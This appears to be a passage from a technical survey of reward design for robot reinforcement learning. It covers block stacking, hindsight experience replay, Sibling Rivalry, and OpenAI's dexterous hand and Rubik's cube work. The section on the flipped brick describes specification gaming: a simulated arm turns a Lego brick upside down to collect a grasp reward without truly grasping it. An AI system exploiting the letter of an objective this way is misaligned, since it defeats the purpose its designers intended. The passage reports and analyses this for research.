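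Unlike the distance, this formula gives 0 to every attempt in which the ball stays below the rim, so a learner that starts there can't improve. The researchers solved this with a demonstration, in which a person moved the arm through the game by hand while the robot recorded its joint movements. When the arm replayed the movement, the ball rose above the rim but missed the cup. The learning algorithm then tried small variations of this movement and shifted the policy towards those with higher rewards.

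In five runs, the arm made its first catch after 42 to 45 attempts and caught the ball regularly after 70 to 80. Each run took about an hour. Someone had to reset the ball after every attempt because the string often got tangled. They also sometimes had to correct the reward by hand when the cameras lost track of the ball.

### The curse of goal specification

Kober and colleagues call the difficulty of writing a reward that produces the intended behaviour the *curse of goal specification*. They describe a trade-off between the complexity of the reward and the difficulty of learning. For ball-in-a-cup, learning was intractable with the natural reward but feasible with a less intuitive one.

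Specifying a reward for the hovering helicopter was fairly easy. The reward had the standard distance and effort terms, with weights set by a rule of thumb. The difficulties that came later were not caused by measurement, since the helicopter estimated its position and angles from sensors and the arm's cameras usually tracked the ball. Every reward also had a closed form, and the corrected ball-in-a-cup formula is hardly longer than the formula for a distance.

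The recipe's assumption that distance shrinks on the way to success was wrong for the ball, which can be within a few centimetres of the cup but on the wrong side. The fix was to specify the direction from which the ball had to arrive. Path-following had a related problem, because the distance to the moving target measured lag as well as accuracy.

Fixed weights did not work for flips, because a penalty on fast control changes that suited a funnel was wrong for a flip. Rewards for reaching tasks also assume that the engineer knows the goal, which for a gripper is a point in space. The target for a tic-toc is a series of positions, speeds and angles that must obey the physics of a helicopter, and the engineers could measure all of these but did not know which values to ask for.

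Demonstrations helped both robots in different ways. The pilot's flights shaped the helicopter's reward by supplying the target path and a standard for adjusting the weights. The person who guided the arm supplied only a starting point, and the arm's reward remained entirely handwritten.

Engineers still use demonstrations for agile tasks. *Perfecting Aircraft Maneuvers with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses logic similar to that of the helicopter work for an aircraft. Where flight data are available, it recommends supervised learning, which can copy a pilot's recorded actions directly. Many legged robots learn from a reward for imitating recorded motion, which a later section covers.

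## Simulated arms that push and stack blocks

Until something touches a block on a table, its distance from the target stays the same whatever the arm does. In ball-in-a-cup, by contrast, almost any movement of the arm affects the ball, because a string connects it to the cup.

Suppose a block lies on a table, its target is 30 cm away in the air, and the reward is minus the distance between them in meters. The arm gets −0.30 per step whether it is moving at random or has its open fingers around the block, about to close. Unlike in Reacher, the reward can't distinguish better actions from worse ones until the arm moves the block, and the arm can't bring the block near the target until it has grasped it.

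Manipulation also happens in stages. To put one block on another, an arm has to reach the first block, grasp it, lift it, carry it and set it down. A mistake in an early stage may not show until later. For example, an arm that grasps a block by one corner can lift it but will struggle to set it down flat.

Some contact tasks avoid most of these difficulties. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, describe an earlier experiment in which two real arms learned to pull a door open in about two hours. The reward had one term for the distance between the hand and the handle and another for the difference between the door's angle and the desired angle. Each arm had a fixed hook instead of fingers, so it didn't have to grasp anything, and the door could only swing on its hinges. The arm and the door also started in the same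 position every time.

### Stacking one brick on another

Popov and colleagues at DeepMind chose a harder task, in which a simulated Jaco arm had to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The policy set the speeds of nine joints, six in the arm and three in the fingers, 20 times a second. Each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds.

The researchers first tried a reward of 1 for every step the first brick sat on the second and 0 otherwise, but no policy learned the full task from it. They then added rewards for two earlier stages. The *reach* reward applied when the point between the fingertips was inside an imaginary box around the first brick, and the *grasp* reward applied when that brick was at least 3 cm above the table. They also added two distance terms, one to guide the hand to the first brick and one to guide the lifted brick to its place on the second. Both terms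 use the expression 1 − tanh²(w·d), where d is the distance and w is a weight, which equals 1 at zero distance and falls towards 0 as the distance grows.

The table shows the reward per step at each stage under the four versions, and what the arm learned:

| | Stacking only | With grasp | With reach and grasp | With distance terms too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand away from the brick | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.125 |
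| Hand at the brick | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Brick lifted | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Brick stacked | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Result | Nothing | Grasping, slowly | Grasping, much sooner | The whole task |

With the full reward, the arm learned in under 10 million steps. Popov and colleagues estimate that this would take 16 real robots less than 10 hours. The trained policy stacked the bricks from 95.5% of 1,000 random starting positions.

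In the third version, the arm learned to pick up the brick and then stopped improving, although the same algorithm could learn to stack from the plain 1-or-0 reward when every attempt began with the brick already in the hand. The grasp reward may explain this. Popov and colleagues report that in some versions the arm would not stack because it would lose the grasp reward before it got the stacking reward.

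An arm that has lifted the brick with 100 steps left gets a reward of 25 by holding on. If it tries to stack, succeeds one time in ten and gets nothing after a failure, it averages about 10. Trying becomes worthwhile only when the arm succeeds more than about a quarter of the time, and it can't become that good without trying. An arm that starts with the brick in its hand and gets no reward for holding it loses nothing by trying. The second distance term helps the arm that is rewarded for holding, because it increases the reward as the brick approaches the right place, where stacking is much more likely to succeed.

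As with Anderson's cart-pole networks, the same reward worked or failed depending on the learner. For both halves of the task, grasping a block and stacking one already in the hand, Popov and colleagues kept the 1-or-0 reward and varied how many times the program updated the neural networks after each step of the simulation. With one update per step, a million steps produced only a few policies that could grasp and none that could stack. With 40 updates, the first successful policies appeared after 200,000 to 300,000 steps.

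The researchers also found a way to do without shaping. They started each attempt at a random point along a successful run by an existing controller. Some of those points were only a few movements away from stacking the brick, so the arm reached the reward of 1 by chance and could then learn the earlier stages. With these starts, every policy learned the full task from the stacking reward alone within a million steps. Starting some attempts with the brick in the hand and the rest with both bricks on the table was not enough. The method works without shaping, but it requires a working controller or a human demonstrator before training begins.

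### The flipped brick

Popov and colleagues briefly mention another failure, in which the arm flipped the brick over because the program calculated the grasp reward from the wrong reference point on the brick.

*Specification gaming*, a 2020 DeepMind article by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, opens with this example of a system that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving its purpose. The reward depended on the height of a point on the brick's bottom face. That face normally rests on the table and rises only when the arm lifts the brick, but turning the brick upside down also raises it and keeps it raised without the arm holding the brick.

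*Specification gaming* describes the reward as depending on the height of the brick's bottom face. A reader asked in the comments why, in that case, the arm did not put the brick upside down on top of the other one, which would have raised the face further. Krakovna replied with a correction, explaining that the arm got a fixed reward once the bottom face was more than 3 cm up. Extra height did not increase the reward, and flipping the brick was the easiest way to get it.

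The mistake in the Lego experiment was in the reward for grasping, an intermediate step, though Krakovna and colleagues use the experiment to show how hard it is to specify the final outcome. They write that a better specification would also require the brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. All four published versions also gave a reward of 1 per step for a stacked brick. If the faulty version did too, flipping was not the best policy under it. An arm that flips the brick by step 20 collects 0.25 per step for 130 steps, or 32.5, while one that stacks it by step 60 collects 90.

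On that reading, the flipped brick was a local optimum. Krakovna and colleagues argue that loopholes become more dangerous as learning algorithms improve. That is true when the loophole gives the highest return, as it does for a cart-pole with a penalty of 1 per step, but a better algorithm might have got past the flipped brick and learned to stack.

The published formula makes a small correction: it uses the height of the brick, with a threshold that the brick can exceed only if the arm is holding it. The simulator had always provided every coordinate of the brick, but the engineers had first chosen the wrong one. Potential-based shaping would also have weakened the incentive to raise the bottom face, because it would have given the 0.25 reward once, when the face went up, instead of at every step.

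### Learning from failed attempts

In *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI cited the Lego reward, with its five carefully weighted terms, as a reason to avoid shaping altogether. They wanted an arm to learn from a reward that distinguishes only success from failure.

"Hindsight Experience Replay" explains its method with a bit-flipping game. The state is a row of n bits, and each action flips one bit. Every attempt starts from a random row and has a random target row. The reward is −1 at every step until the row matches the target. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so a learner will practically never reach the target by chance. It learns nothing because every reward it receives is −1. A bonus for visiting new states doesn't help, because there are far too many to visit.

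Suppose a row of four bits starts at 0000 and the target is 1011. The learner flips bits 2, 3, 2 and 4, which gives 0100, 0110, 0010 and 0011. It never reaches the target, so it gets a reward of −1 at every step. The same flips would have succeeded if the target had been 0011. *Hindsight experience replay*, or HER, stores the attempt a second time with 0011 as the target, which changes the last reward to 0.

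The full procedure is:

1. Give the policy the goal as an input, along with the state.
2. Make an attempt at some goal, and store every step with the reward for that goal.
3. Pick a goal that the attempt did achieve, such as the final position of the block. Store every step again with that goal, and recalculate the rewards.
4. Train the networks on a random sample of the stored steps, and repeat.

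Step 3 is valid because the goal affects which actions the policy chooses but not their effects. A push that moves a block 10 cm to the left would have done so whatever the target was. The method needs a learning algorithm that can use actions chosen for another purpose, such as Q-learning, which OBELIX used. It also needs a neural network that can generalise from targets the arm has reached to those it has not.

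Using hindsight experience replay (HER) raised the largest switch game the learner could solve from 13 bits, or 8,192 possible rows, to 50 bits.

Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained a simulated Fetch arm, which has seven joints and a two-fingered gripper, on three tasks. In *pushing*, the arm had to move a 5 cm box across a table with its fingers locked. In *sliding*, it had to hit a puck so that it stopped at a target out of the arm's reach. In *pick-and-place*, the target was in the air. The reward at each step was 0 if the object was within a set distance of the target and −1 otherwise. The reported success rates counted attempts that ended with the object within 7 cm of the target, or 20 cm for sliding.

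The learning algorithm alone solved none of the tasks. Adding a bonus for visiting rarely seen states brought some progress, but only on sliding. With HER, the arm learned all three tasks almost perfectly, though sliding required a better choice of substitute goals. Choosing them from positions the object reached later in the same attempt worked better than using only its final position, and four or eight substitute goals per step gave the best results.

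For pick-and-place, the researchers also began half of the training attempts from a recorded state in which the gripper already held the box. At first they could not train any policy without these starts, but they later found that they could leave them out if some of the targets were on the table.

When run on a real Fetch arm without further training, the pick-and-place policy succeeded in only two of five trials. It failed in the others because its training had not included errors in the box's estimated position. After retraining in simulation with random errors of about 1 cm, it succeeded in all five trials, though five trials are very few.

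### Distance rewards against success-only rewards

Andrychowicz and colleagues also replaced the success-only reward with a distance reward on the same three tasks. If d is the object's distance from the target before an action and d′ is the distance after it, the reward was

r = λ·dᵖ − d′ᵖ

They tried λ = 0 and λ = 1, and p = 1 and p = 2. With λ = 0, the reward penalizes distance; with λ = 1, it rewards progress, as the bicycle's corrected reward does.

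The arm failed all three tasks with every version of these rewards, with or without HER. Rescaling the distances, capping the large ones and adding a term to draw the gripper towards the object didn't help either.

They offer two explanations. One is that a distance reward differs greatly from the measure of success, which is whether the object ends up within the tolerance. In the best version they tried, with p = 2 and λ = 0, moving a box from 20 cm to 18 cm from the target raises the reward by 0.0076 per step, although both positions count as failures. Moving it from 8 cm to 6 cm turns a failure into a success but raises the reward by only 0.0028.

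The other explanation is that distance rewards penalise clumsy attempts. An arm that pushes the box the wrong way loses reward, so an arm that can't control the box yet may learn not to touch it. Andrychowicz and colleagues saw this in some of their experiments.

A simple calculation supports them. Suppose the box is 20 cm from the target and an untrained arm knocks it 2 cm in a random direction. The average squared distance rises from 0.0400 to 0.0404 square metres, because knocks away from the target add slightly more than knocks toward it subtract. Ten random knocks bring the average to 0.044. If the arm stays away from the box, the squared distance remains 0.0400, so not touching the box is a local optimum. The same is true when the reward is for progress, since random knocks produce negative progress on average. The success-only reward does not penalize a bad push, and HER turns the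 push into a useful example of how to move the box to where it ended up.

None of the distance rewards that Andrychowicz and colleagues list included a bonus for success, so their experiment tested shaping more narrowly than it first appears to. The bonus may have mattered, because Selder and colleagues found that their simulated arm needed both a bonus and a distance term to press buttons reliably. Andrychowicz and colleagues accept that every task has some reward that makes it easy, and that the Lego arm learned from a more complicated reward than the ones they tested. But they object that finding such a reward takes so much knowledge of the task that writing the movements by hand may sometimes be no harder.

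HER also doesn't remove the need for a reward formula. The engineer still has to write a test for success that the program can compute, which for a box is whether it is within a set distance of its target.

Other researchers took up the idea within months. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) used HER with the same kind of reward, on the grounds that a shaped reward is hard to design for complex tasks and may bias the policy towards worse behaviour. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) reused the three tasks from the HER paper but left out the recorded grasp. Without it, HER alone failed every time on one task, almost certainly pick-and-place. Demonstrations combined with the success-only reward did much better than HER.

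### When getting closer is a trap

In *Keeping Your Distance*, Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) took the opposite approach and tried to repair the distance reward. They start from what they call the naive reward, which is 1 if an attempt ends within a set distance of the goal and minus the remaining distance if it doesn't. This reward is highest at the goal, so the best policy is one that gets there, but training can get stuck in local optima, such as the spot where an arm presses against a wall.

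If the engineer knows where such a spot is, the reward can include a bonus for staying away from it. Trott and colleagues call the spot an *anti-goal*. For an attempt that fails, the reward becomes

r = −(distance to the goal) + (distance to the anti-goal)

with a maximum of 0. But the engineer usually doesn't know where the learner will get stuck, so their method, Sibling Rivalry, finds the spot from the learner's behaviour. The policy makes two attempts from the same start at the same goal. Each attempt's anti-goal is the place where the other one ended.

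If both attempts end pressed against the same point on a wall, 5 cm from the goal, each gets −0.05. If one ends there and the other ends 12 cm from the goal and 10 cm from the first, the second gets −0.12 + 0.10 = −0.02, which is better than the −0.05 it would get at the wall. Under the naive reward it would get −0.12, and training would push it back toward the wall.

The attempt that ended closer to the goal gets 0 in this example, so learning from it would lead the policy back to the wall. The program therefore discards that attempt unless it reached the goal or ended within a set distance ε of the other attempt. As more attempts succeed, the reward turns into the success-only reward.

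Trott and colleagues tested this with five training runs per method. In a maze where a point must get past several walls, the naive reward never led to the goal, HER reached it in one run, and Sibling Rivalry reached it in all five. In a U-shaped maze for a simulated four-legged robot, the naive reward failed every time. HER reached the goal in three runs but never became reliable, and Sibling Rivalry succeeded in every run.

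A drawing task, which has no walls, is more like the case of the arm that wouldn't touch its box. On a grid of 13 × 13 pixels, all off at the start, the learner has to move around and switch pixels on to match a picture. The distance is the number of wrong pixels. If the picture has 20 pixels on, switching on a random pixel at the start increases the distance 149 times out of 169. With the naive reward, the learner soon stopped switching pixels and never made progress. Similarly, in a version of Minecraft, a learner that had to build a structure stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 attempts. Sibling Rivalry fixed the problem in both tasks.

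On the pixel grid, each correct switch reduces the distance to the goal, so the learner never has to move away from the goal to reach it. The naive reward failed there because the learner started out bad at the task and stopped attempting it before it improved. Andrychowicz and colleagues suspected that the same thing happened with their arm.

Sibling Rivalry requires control over where each attempt starts and what its goal is, which is easy in a simulator but slow on a real table. Trott and colleagues say the method needs no extra reward engineering, but someone still has to choose ε. In their longest U-shaped maze, where almost every point on the way out is further from the goal than the trap, success depended on choosing it carefully. They also didn't test the method on a robot arm, so it's unclear whether it would help with grasping.

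### Success-only rewards on today's arms

Much of the recent work on real arms uses success-only rewards. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine, 2026) cites ten robotics papers that use no other kind of reward, including work by Ankile, Simeonov and colleagues (2025) on precise assembly. It gives no count of papers that still use other rewards, so the share that use only success rewards is unknown.

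The main change since 2017 is that engineers now usually start with a policy that has learned to copy human demonstrations, then improve it with reinforcement learning. One such policy, π₀, has 3.3 billion parameters and turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Tsao and colleagues picked four simulated tasks on which π₀ succeeded 10% to 30% of the time. At 20%, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is about 99%, so the learner can compare successes with failures from the beginning. Popov and colleagues also gave the Lego arm early successes, by starting it from positions taken from a working controller.

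Success-only rewards also remove the need for a reward formula on a real arm. Tsao and colleagues trained a WidowX arm to put corn in a pot, open a drawer and cover a knife with a cloth. A person watched each attempt and gave a reward of 1 if it succeeded, so nobody had to define "the knife is covered" in coordinates or fit the table with sensors to measure it.

But a single reward at the end gives little information about which earlier actions led to it. Researchers call this the *credit assignment* problem, and Tsao and colleagues say it often makes learning slow or ineffective. It is the main reason people still want dense rewards. Some write them by hand, as with the Meta-World benchmark's staged rewards (covered later). Others learn them from demonstrations or use a vision-language model, which can interpret images, to estimate how far along the task is.

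Tsao and colleagues get a dense reward from the robot's own record of successes and failures:

r = (1 on success) + λ·log(w⁺/w⁻)

w⁺ is how often past successful attempts included this action in this state, w⁻ is the same for failed attempts, and λ is a weight. If an action appears in 30% of successes and 10% of failures, the logarithm of w⁺/w⁻ is about 1.1. If the percentages are reversed, it is about −1.1. The program caps the logarithm so that rare actions don't dominate.

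Camera images never repeat exactly, so counting doesn't work on a real robot. The researchers instead train a classifier to estimate the probability f that a step came from a successful attempt rather than a failed one, and the program uses log(f/(1 − f)). At f = 0.75 this is again about 1.1. The classifier keeps learning as the robot makes new attempts.

Tsao and colleagues prove that this shaping reward leaves the best policy unchanged if the same action in the same state always has the same result, because an action that once led to success can then do so again. The reward is not potential-based. Ng and colleagues had shown that shaping rewards of that kind can change the best policy on some task, but this one is built from data on the task at hand. On a real table the same action can have different results, so the evidence for the WidowX arm has to come from the experiments.

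The arm succeeded over 80% of the time on all three tasks. With the success-only reward, it did not improve on the corn and the drawer, and it learned more slowly on the cloth. Each measurement comes from 20 attempts, so a rate of 80% could be off by nearly 10 points either way, but chance is less likely to explain a gap between learning and not learning. On the four simulated tasks, π₀ reached 90% in about half as many steps with the dense reward.

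In one experiment, Tsao and colleagues trained simulated arms from scratch on two tasks with 200 demonstrations each. Success-only rewards did much worse than the new dense reward. An older method called GAIL, which rewards the arm for resembling the demonstrations and ignores whether it succeeds, did as well as the dense reward, so the success signal made no difference. The researchers think the tasks were simple enough for a few good examples to show what success looked like.

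## A robot hand that turns a block

A humanlike robot hand should be a good test of whether having many joints is enough to make a hand-written reward fail. The Shadow Dexterous Hand has 24 joints, which 20 motors move through tendons, while the arm that stacked Lego bricks had nine. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2018) trained a policy to turn a block in the Shadow hand until it matched a target orientation, using a reward with three terms.

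The block starts on the palm. Every 80 milliseconds the policy sets how far each motor should move its joint. When the block is within 0.4 radian (about 23°) of the target orientation, the target counts as reached and the program picks a new one. A training episode ends after 50 targets, after 8 seconds without reaching one, or when the block falls.

### Paying for the change in angle

The reward at each step is

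r = (d − d′) + 5·[target reached] − 20·[block dropped]

Here d is the angle between the block and its target before the action, d′ is the angle after it, and each bracket equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise.

Over n steps towards one target, the first term adds up to

(d₀ − d₁) + (d₁ − d₂) + … + (dₙ₋₁ − dₙ) = d₀ − dₙ

because the angles in between cancel. Suppose the block starts 1.57 radians (90°) away, and the angle then goes to 1.20, back up to 1.40, and on to 0.80 and 0.39. The rewards are 0.37, −0.20, 0.60 and 0.41. They add up to 1.18, which is 1.57 − 0.39, and the slip in the second step made no difference to the total.

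Turning the block back and forth therefore earns nothing before discounting. This is potential-based shaping with minus the angle as the potential, but it leaves out the discount factor, as Jeon and colleagues later did for their running humanoid. The omission is harmless here because, at the researchers' discount factor of 0.998, a hand that turned the block half a radian towards the target and back again forever would collect only about 0.25 in total, a twentieth of one bonus.

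Most of the reward comes from the bonus. A block that starts 90° from its target earns about 1.2 for the turn and 5 for reaching the target. The penalty for dropping it is 20, more than the reward for three such successes. Ignoring discounting, trying for a target is better than holding the block still only if the hand drops it in fewer than about one in four attempts. A much larger penalty could have made holding still the better choice early in training, when the hand often dropped the block, as the grasp reward did for the Lego arm.

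The reward formula has no term for touching the block, for the shape of the grasp or for effort. The researchers protected the motors from jerky commands by averaging each command with earlier ones before sending it to the hand, rather than by adding an action penalty to the reward. The hand still learned several grasps that people use, such as pinching the block between fingertips or holding it with two fingers and the thumb. It also learned to reposition its fingers one after another and to let gravity turn the block. It tended to use the little finger for precise grasps, probably because that finger has an extra joint on this hand.

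Andrychowicz had tried a progress reward of the same form the year before, on a simulated arm that had to push, slide and lift objects, and it had failed. Unlike the hand's reward, the arm's had no bonus for success. The arm also had to reach the object before it could move it, and it had far less practice. We can't tell from these two results which difference mattered most, but the arm had fewer joints than the hand, which should have made learning easier.

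### Targets, random physics and a century of practice

The sequence of targets serves some purposes that might otherwise have needed a longer reward formula. Reaching a target brings a new one, so the hand can't collect the bonus twice by staying where it is. Each new attempt also begins with the block wherever the last one left it, so the hand practises from the awkward positions its own movements produce.

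Training took place entirely in simulation, and the simulator was a rough copy of the real hand. For example, it drove the joints directly instead of through tendons and treated the fingertips as rigid. To compensate, the researchers trained on many slightly different simulators, a method called *domain randomisation*. In each episode the program changed the size of the block by up to 5%, its friction by up to 30%, and the masses of the block and the hand's parts by up to half. It also delayed some commands, briefly hid fingertips from the tracking system, and pushed the block at random.

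The policy had to cope with all of these at once, so it needed much more practice. It took about 3 years of simulated experience to learn the task in a single fixed simulator, and about 100 years to reach the same level with full randomisation. On 6,144 processor cores, this took 1.5 hours and 50 hours of real time respectively.

To see what the randomisation was worth, the researchers trained five policies with the same reward and ran each on the real hand ten times. They counted how many targets in a row the hand reached before it dropped the block, got stuck or reached 50:

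| Training simulator | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Everything randomised | 18.8 | 13 |
| No noise in the measurements | 15.1 | 8.5 |
| Fixed physics | 3.5 | 2 |
| No delays, pushes or similar effects | 3.5 | 2 |
| Nothing randomised | 1.1 | 0 |

The policy also needed a memory. Without one, the median on the real hand fell from 13 to about 3. The memory probably helped the policy adapt to the particular hand and block, because after five seconds of handling, researchers could tell from its contents in 80% of cases whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

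The full results compare simulation with the real hand:

| Task | Simulation, average | Simulation, median | Real hand, average | Real hand, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 43.4 | 50 | 18.8 | 13 |
| Block, wrist locked | 44.2 | 50 | 26.4 | 28.5 |
| Block, tracked by cameras alone | 30.0 | 33 | 15.2 | 11.5 |
| Eight-sided prism | 29.0 | 30 | 7.8 | 5 |

The ten real runs with the block reached between 1 and 50 targets, so the averages are rough. In simulation, the median run got the maximum score, so the three reward terms were enough to teach the task. The remaining shortfall came from differences between the simulator and the real hand.

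Locking one wrist joint helped on the real hand, where the most common failure was dropping the block while the wrist tilted down. But the researchers had trouble training a policy from scratch with that joint locked, so they adapted one that had learned with it free.

### The same reward and a Rubik's cube

The next year, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) used the same reward, including the bonus of 5 and the penalty of 20, except that d covered the angles of the cube's faces as well as the orientation of the whole cube.

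An existing program, the Kociemba solver, computed the list of moves that would solve the puzzle, and the policy carried them out one at a time. The researchers found that turning the top face was far easier than turning any other, so they split each move into a *flip*, which brings the face to be turned to the top, and a *rotation* of that face by 90°.

With this division of labour, the reward could be based on the angle left in the next quarter turn, which shrinks as the hand turns the face. Distance to a solved cube is harder to define usefully, because a person solving one often has to break up finished parts on the way.

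The researchers' main addition was *automatic domain randomisation*. Training starts in a single simulator that matches measurements of the real hand. The program regularly tests the policy with one property, such as friction, set to the edge of its current range. The program then widens the range if the policy does well and narrows it if the policy does badly. Training ran for several months and used about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

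For the tests, the hand started with a solved cube and had to scramble it by a fixed sequence of 26 rotations and 17 flips, which is as hard as solving it from there. Each policy had ten tries:

| Training | Average moves completed | Half the sequence | Full sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand, about 2 weeks | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, about 2 weeks | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, several months | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
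| Same policy, using cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

Half the sequence corresponds to a cube that needs 15 rotations. The full sequence corresponds to one that needs 26, the most any cube needs, and very few need that many. The success rates OpenAI publicised, 60% for half the sequence and 20% for all of it, represent six and two successes in ten tries, using a cube with internal sensors that measured the angles of its faces.

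Design News' *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community* reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI claims, objected that the hand relied on an algorithm that could already solve the cube. He also pointed to the 20% success rate on the hardest cubes. His criticism is fair as a complaint about publicity, but the paper says the problem was sensing and control, and OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube*, the announcement he attacked, also names the solver.

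According to the announcement, the first success in simulation came in July 2017, and success on the real hand took two more years. The researchers also returned to the block, and their results again suggest that the reward wasn't what limited the hand's performance. When they ran the 2018 policy on their updated hardware, its average fell from 18.8 targets to 4.0. A new policy, trained for months with the old reward and automatic randomisation, averaged 32, with a median of 42.

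### When the hand has to fetch the object first

A block on the palm is an easy place to start, since nearly any finger movement turns it a little. In *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017) gave a simulated hand with 24 joints three tasks without that advantage: picking up a ball and carrying it to a target, undoing a latch and opening a door, and picking up a hammer and driving in a nail. A fourth task, turning a pen to match a target orientation, began with the pen in the hand.

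When rewarded only for success, the hand never succeeded by chance at the first three tasks, so it learned nothing from them. It did learn to turn the pen, though slowly. All four tasks used the same hand, so the difference comes from how far the starting position is from the first success.

Rajeswaran and colleagues then wrote a shaped reward for each task. With one of their two learning algorithms, the hand learned all four tasks, but only after what they call careful, laborious shaping. The other algorithm failed despite considerable tuning.

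Their alternative was to record 25 demonstrations of each task and go back to the success-only reward. A person wearing a sensor glove and a virtual reality headset moved the simulated hand. The method, called DAPG, has two stages:

1. Train the policy to copy the demonstrated actions. The copy usually fails. With the hammer, for example, it could often pick it up but seldom swung it near the nail.
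2. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning, with an added pull towards the demonstrated actions. The pull's weight shrinks by 5% each round, so after 50 rounds it has about 8% of its initial strength and no longer holds the policy to the person's level.

The table gives the hours of simulated robot time until the hand succeeded 90% of the time:

| Task | Success-only reward | Shaped reward | Demonstrations and success-only reward |
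|---|---|---|---|
| Move a ball | never | 98 | 5.8 |
| Hammer a nail | never | 50 | 6.1 |
| Open a door | never | 16.2 | 4.7 |
| Turn a pen | 322 | 96 | 3.3 |

Demonstrations cut the training time by a factor of between 3 and 29. Turning a pen without feeling it was too hard to demonstrate in virtual reality, though, so the demonstrations for that task came from a policy that had already trained for a long time on a well-shaped, hand-written reward. The pen's 3.3 hours therefore make the method look better than it was.

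The second difference was robustness. When the researchers changed the ball's mass and size after training, the policy trained with the shaped reward performed poorly on objects unlike the original, while the policy trained with demonstrations did much better. They then trained on many different balls from the start. With demonstrations, the hand could learn this in about the time it had needed for one ball, but with the shaped reward it could not.

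The advantage has limits. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corrective Demonstrations and a Low-Cost Sensor* (2022) repeated the ball task with the original demonstrations. The policy succeeded more than 95% of the time within the 30 cm-wide strip of table where it had trained, but 69% of the time over the full 50 cm.

The third difference was how the motion looked. With shaped rewards, the hand gripped the hammer oddly, held its fingers in strange positions while picking up the ball, and used its wrist to undo the latch. With demonstrations, it moved much more like a person's hand. Rajeswaran and colleagues concede that this is hard to measure and refer readers to their video. They blame the odd motion on the reward, because people have good intuitions about how to do such tasks but find it hard to express those intuitions as a formula.

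OpenAI's hand is a partial counterexample, since it learned humanlike grasps and robust handling with no demonstrations and a reward formula that ignores the fingers. It also had 30 times more practice than the fixed simulator required. An awkward trick that works only for one block and one level of friction would fail in most of the randomised simulators, so the randomisation may have supplied some of what Rajeswaran and colleagues got from demonstrations by a person wearing a glove, though the demonstrations required much less practice.

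They tested only in simulation. In a follow-up on Robohub, researchers trained real hands, without a simulator, on tasks such as turning a valve, and found that demonstrations sped up learning there too. One of the hands had three fingers and cost less than $2,500.

### Rewards for hands in 2025 and 2026

Many researchers have since dropped the reward and instead train the hand to copy people. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 methods for robot hands. In 2023, papers on training in simulation outnumbered those on training from demonstrations by 13 to 4. In 2025, 22 of 34 papers used demonstrations, as did 8 of 13 in 2026 up to the time of the survey. Abuelsamen describes this as trading the problem of designing rewards for that of collecting data.

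Reinforcement learning in simulation still accounts for 54 of the 113 methods, and OpenAI's work shaped how researchers test them. Most later papers on turning objects in the hand keep its tolerance of 0.4 radian or tighten it. *EigenDEXplore* (2026) still counts consecutive successes at turning a cube. It uses automatic domain randomisation, and guides exploration with data on human hand postures. But Abuelsamen warns against comparing such scores between papers, because papers differ in when they stop a trial and only 70 of the 113 state the number of trials.

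Some current rewards are still close to the standard recipe. In *DexRepNet++* (2026), the reward for turning an object has four terms, including distance, orientation and a success bonus, and the hand learns from scratch. For grasping, the policy first copies human demonstrations. *COWBOY* (2026) trains a hand to grasp objects from above with five terms:

r = 1.0·e^(−5h) + 4.0·L·e^(−5g) + 2.0·L + 0.5·C − 0.001·‖a‖²

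Here h is the distance from the object to the farthest of a set of points on the hand, g is the object's distance from its goal, and C rewards curling the fingers once the hand is close. L is 1 when the object is off the table and the hand is within 15 cm, and 0 otherwise. Nearly all the reward for moving the object depends on L, so an arm could not earn it by turning the object over on the table, as the Lego arm did with its brick. A version for grasping from the side adds a sixth term for the hand's orientation.

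Other formulas are much longer. *WM-Craftnet* (2026) uses 12 terms to make a 22-joint hand rotate an object. One rewards spin about the chosen axis, up to a maximum speed. The rest penalize drift, wobble, torque, mechanical work and large actions, and reward keeping the fingertips near the object and the hand in a natural posture. OpenAI's three terms concerned only getting the block to its target, while these also specify the style of movement, which may explain much of the extra length. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) rewards each finger for pressing with a set force. It also reports that policies trained without explicit coordination often settle into unnatural postures. Engineers no longer write all of these formulas themselves. *Text2Touch* (2025) has language models write rewards for rotating objects by touch, which the section after next covers.

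A growing number of methods convert a recorded human movement into a target path for the robot hand and the object, then reward the robot for following it closely. The aerobatic helicopter's reward used the pilot's flights in the same way. *Dex-X* (2026) organises its reward into eight groups, with 18 weights just for tracking the wrist and fingers. The wrist's position has a weight of 4, and the tip of the thumb counts for slightly more than the tip of the little finger. *DexDuet* (2026), which trains two hands together, also rewards touching the object where the person did. That term has ten times the weight of the one for matching the person's hand positions, presumably because a hand can match a pose closely and still miss the object by a few millimetres.

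These rewards can be short. Feng, Leung and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimalist Retargeting-Guided Reinforcement Learning Recipe for Dexterous Manipulation*, call reward engineering one of the bottlenecks in applying reinforcement learning to many tasks, and use the same five terms for all their tasks. The main term is e^(−ε/σ), where ε is the average distance between a set of points on the object and their positions in the demonstration at that moment, and σ sets how sharply the reward falls as ε grows. The others track the object's velocity and the wrist, and penalize large or abrupt actions.

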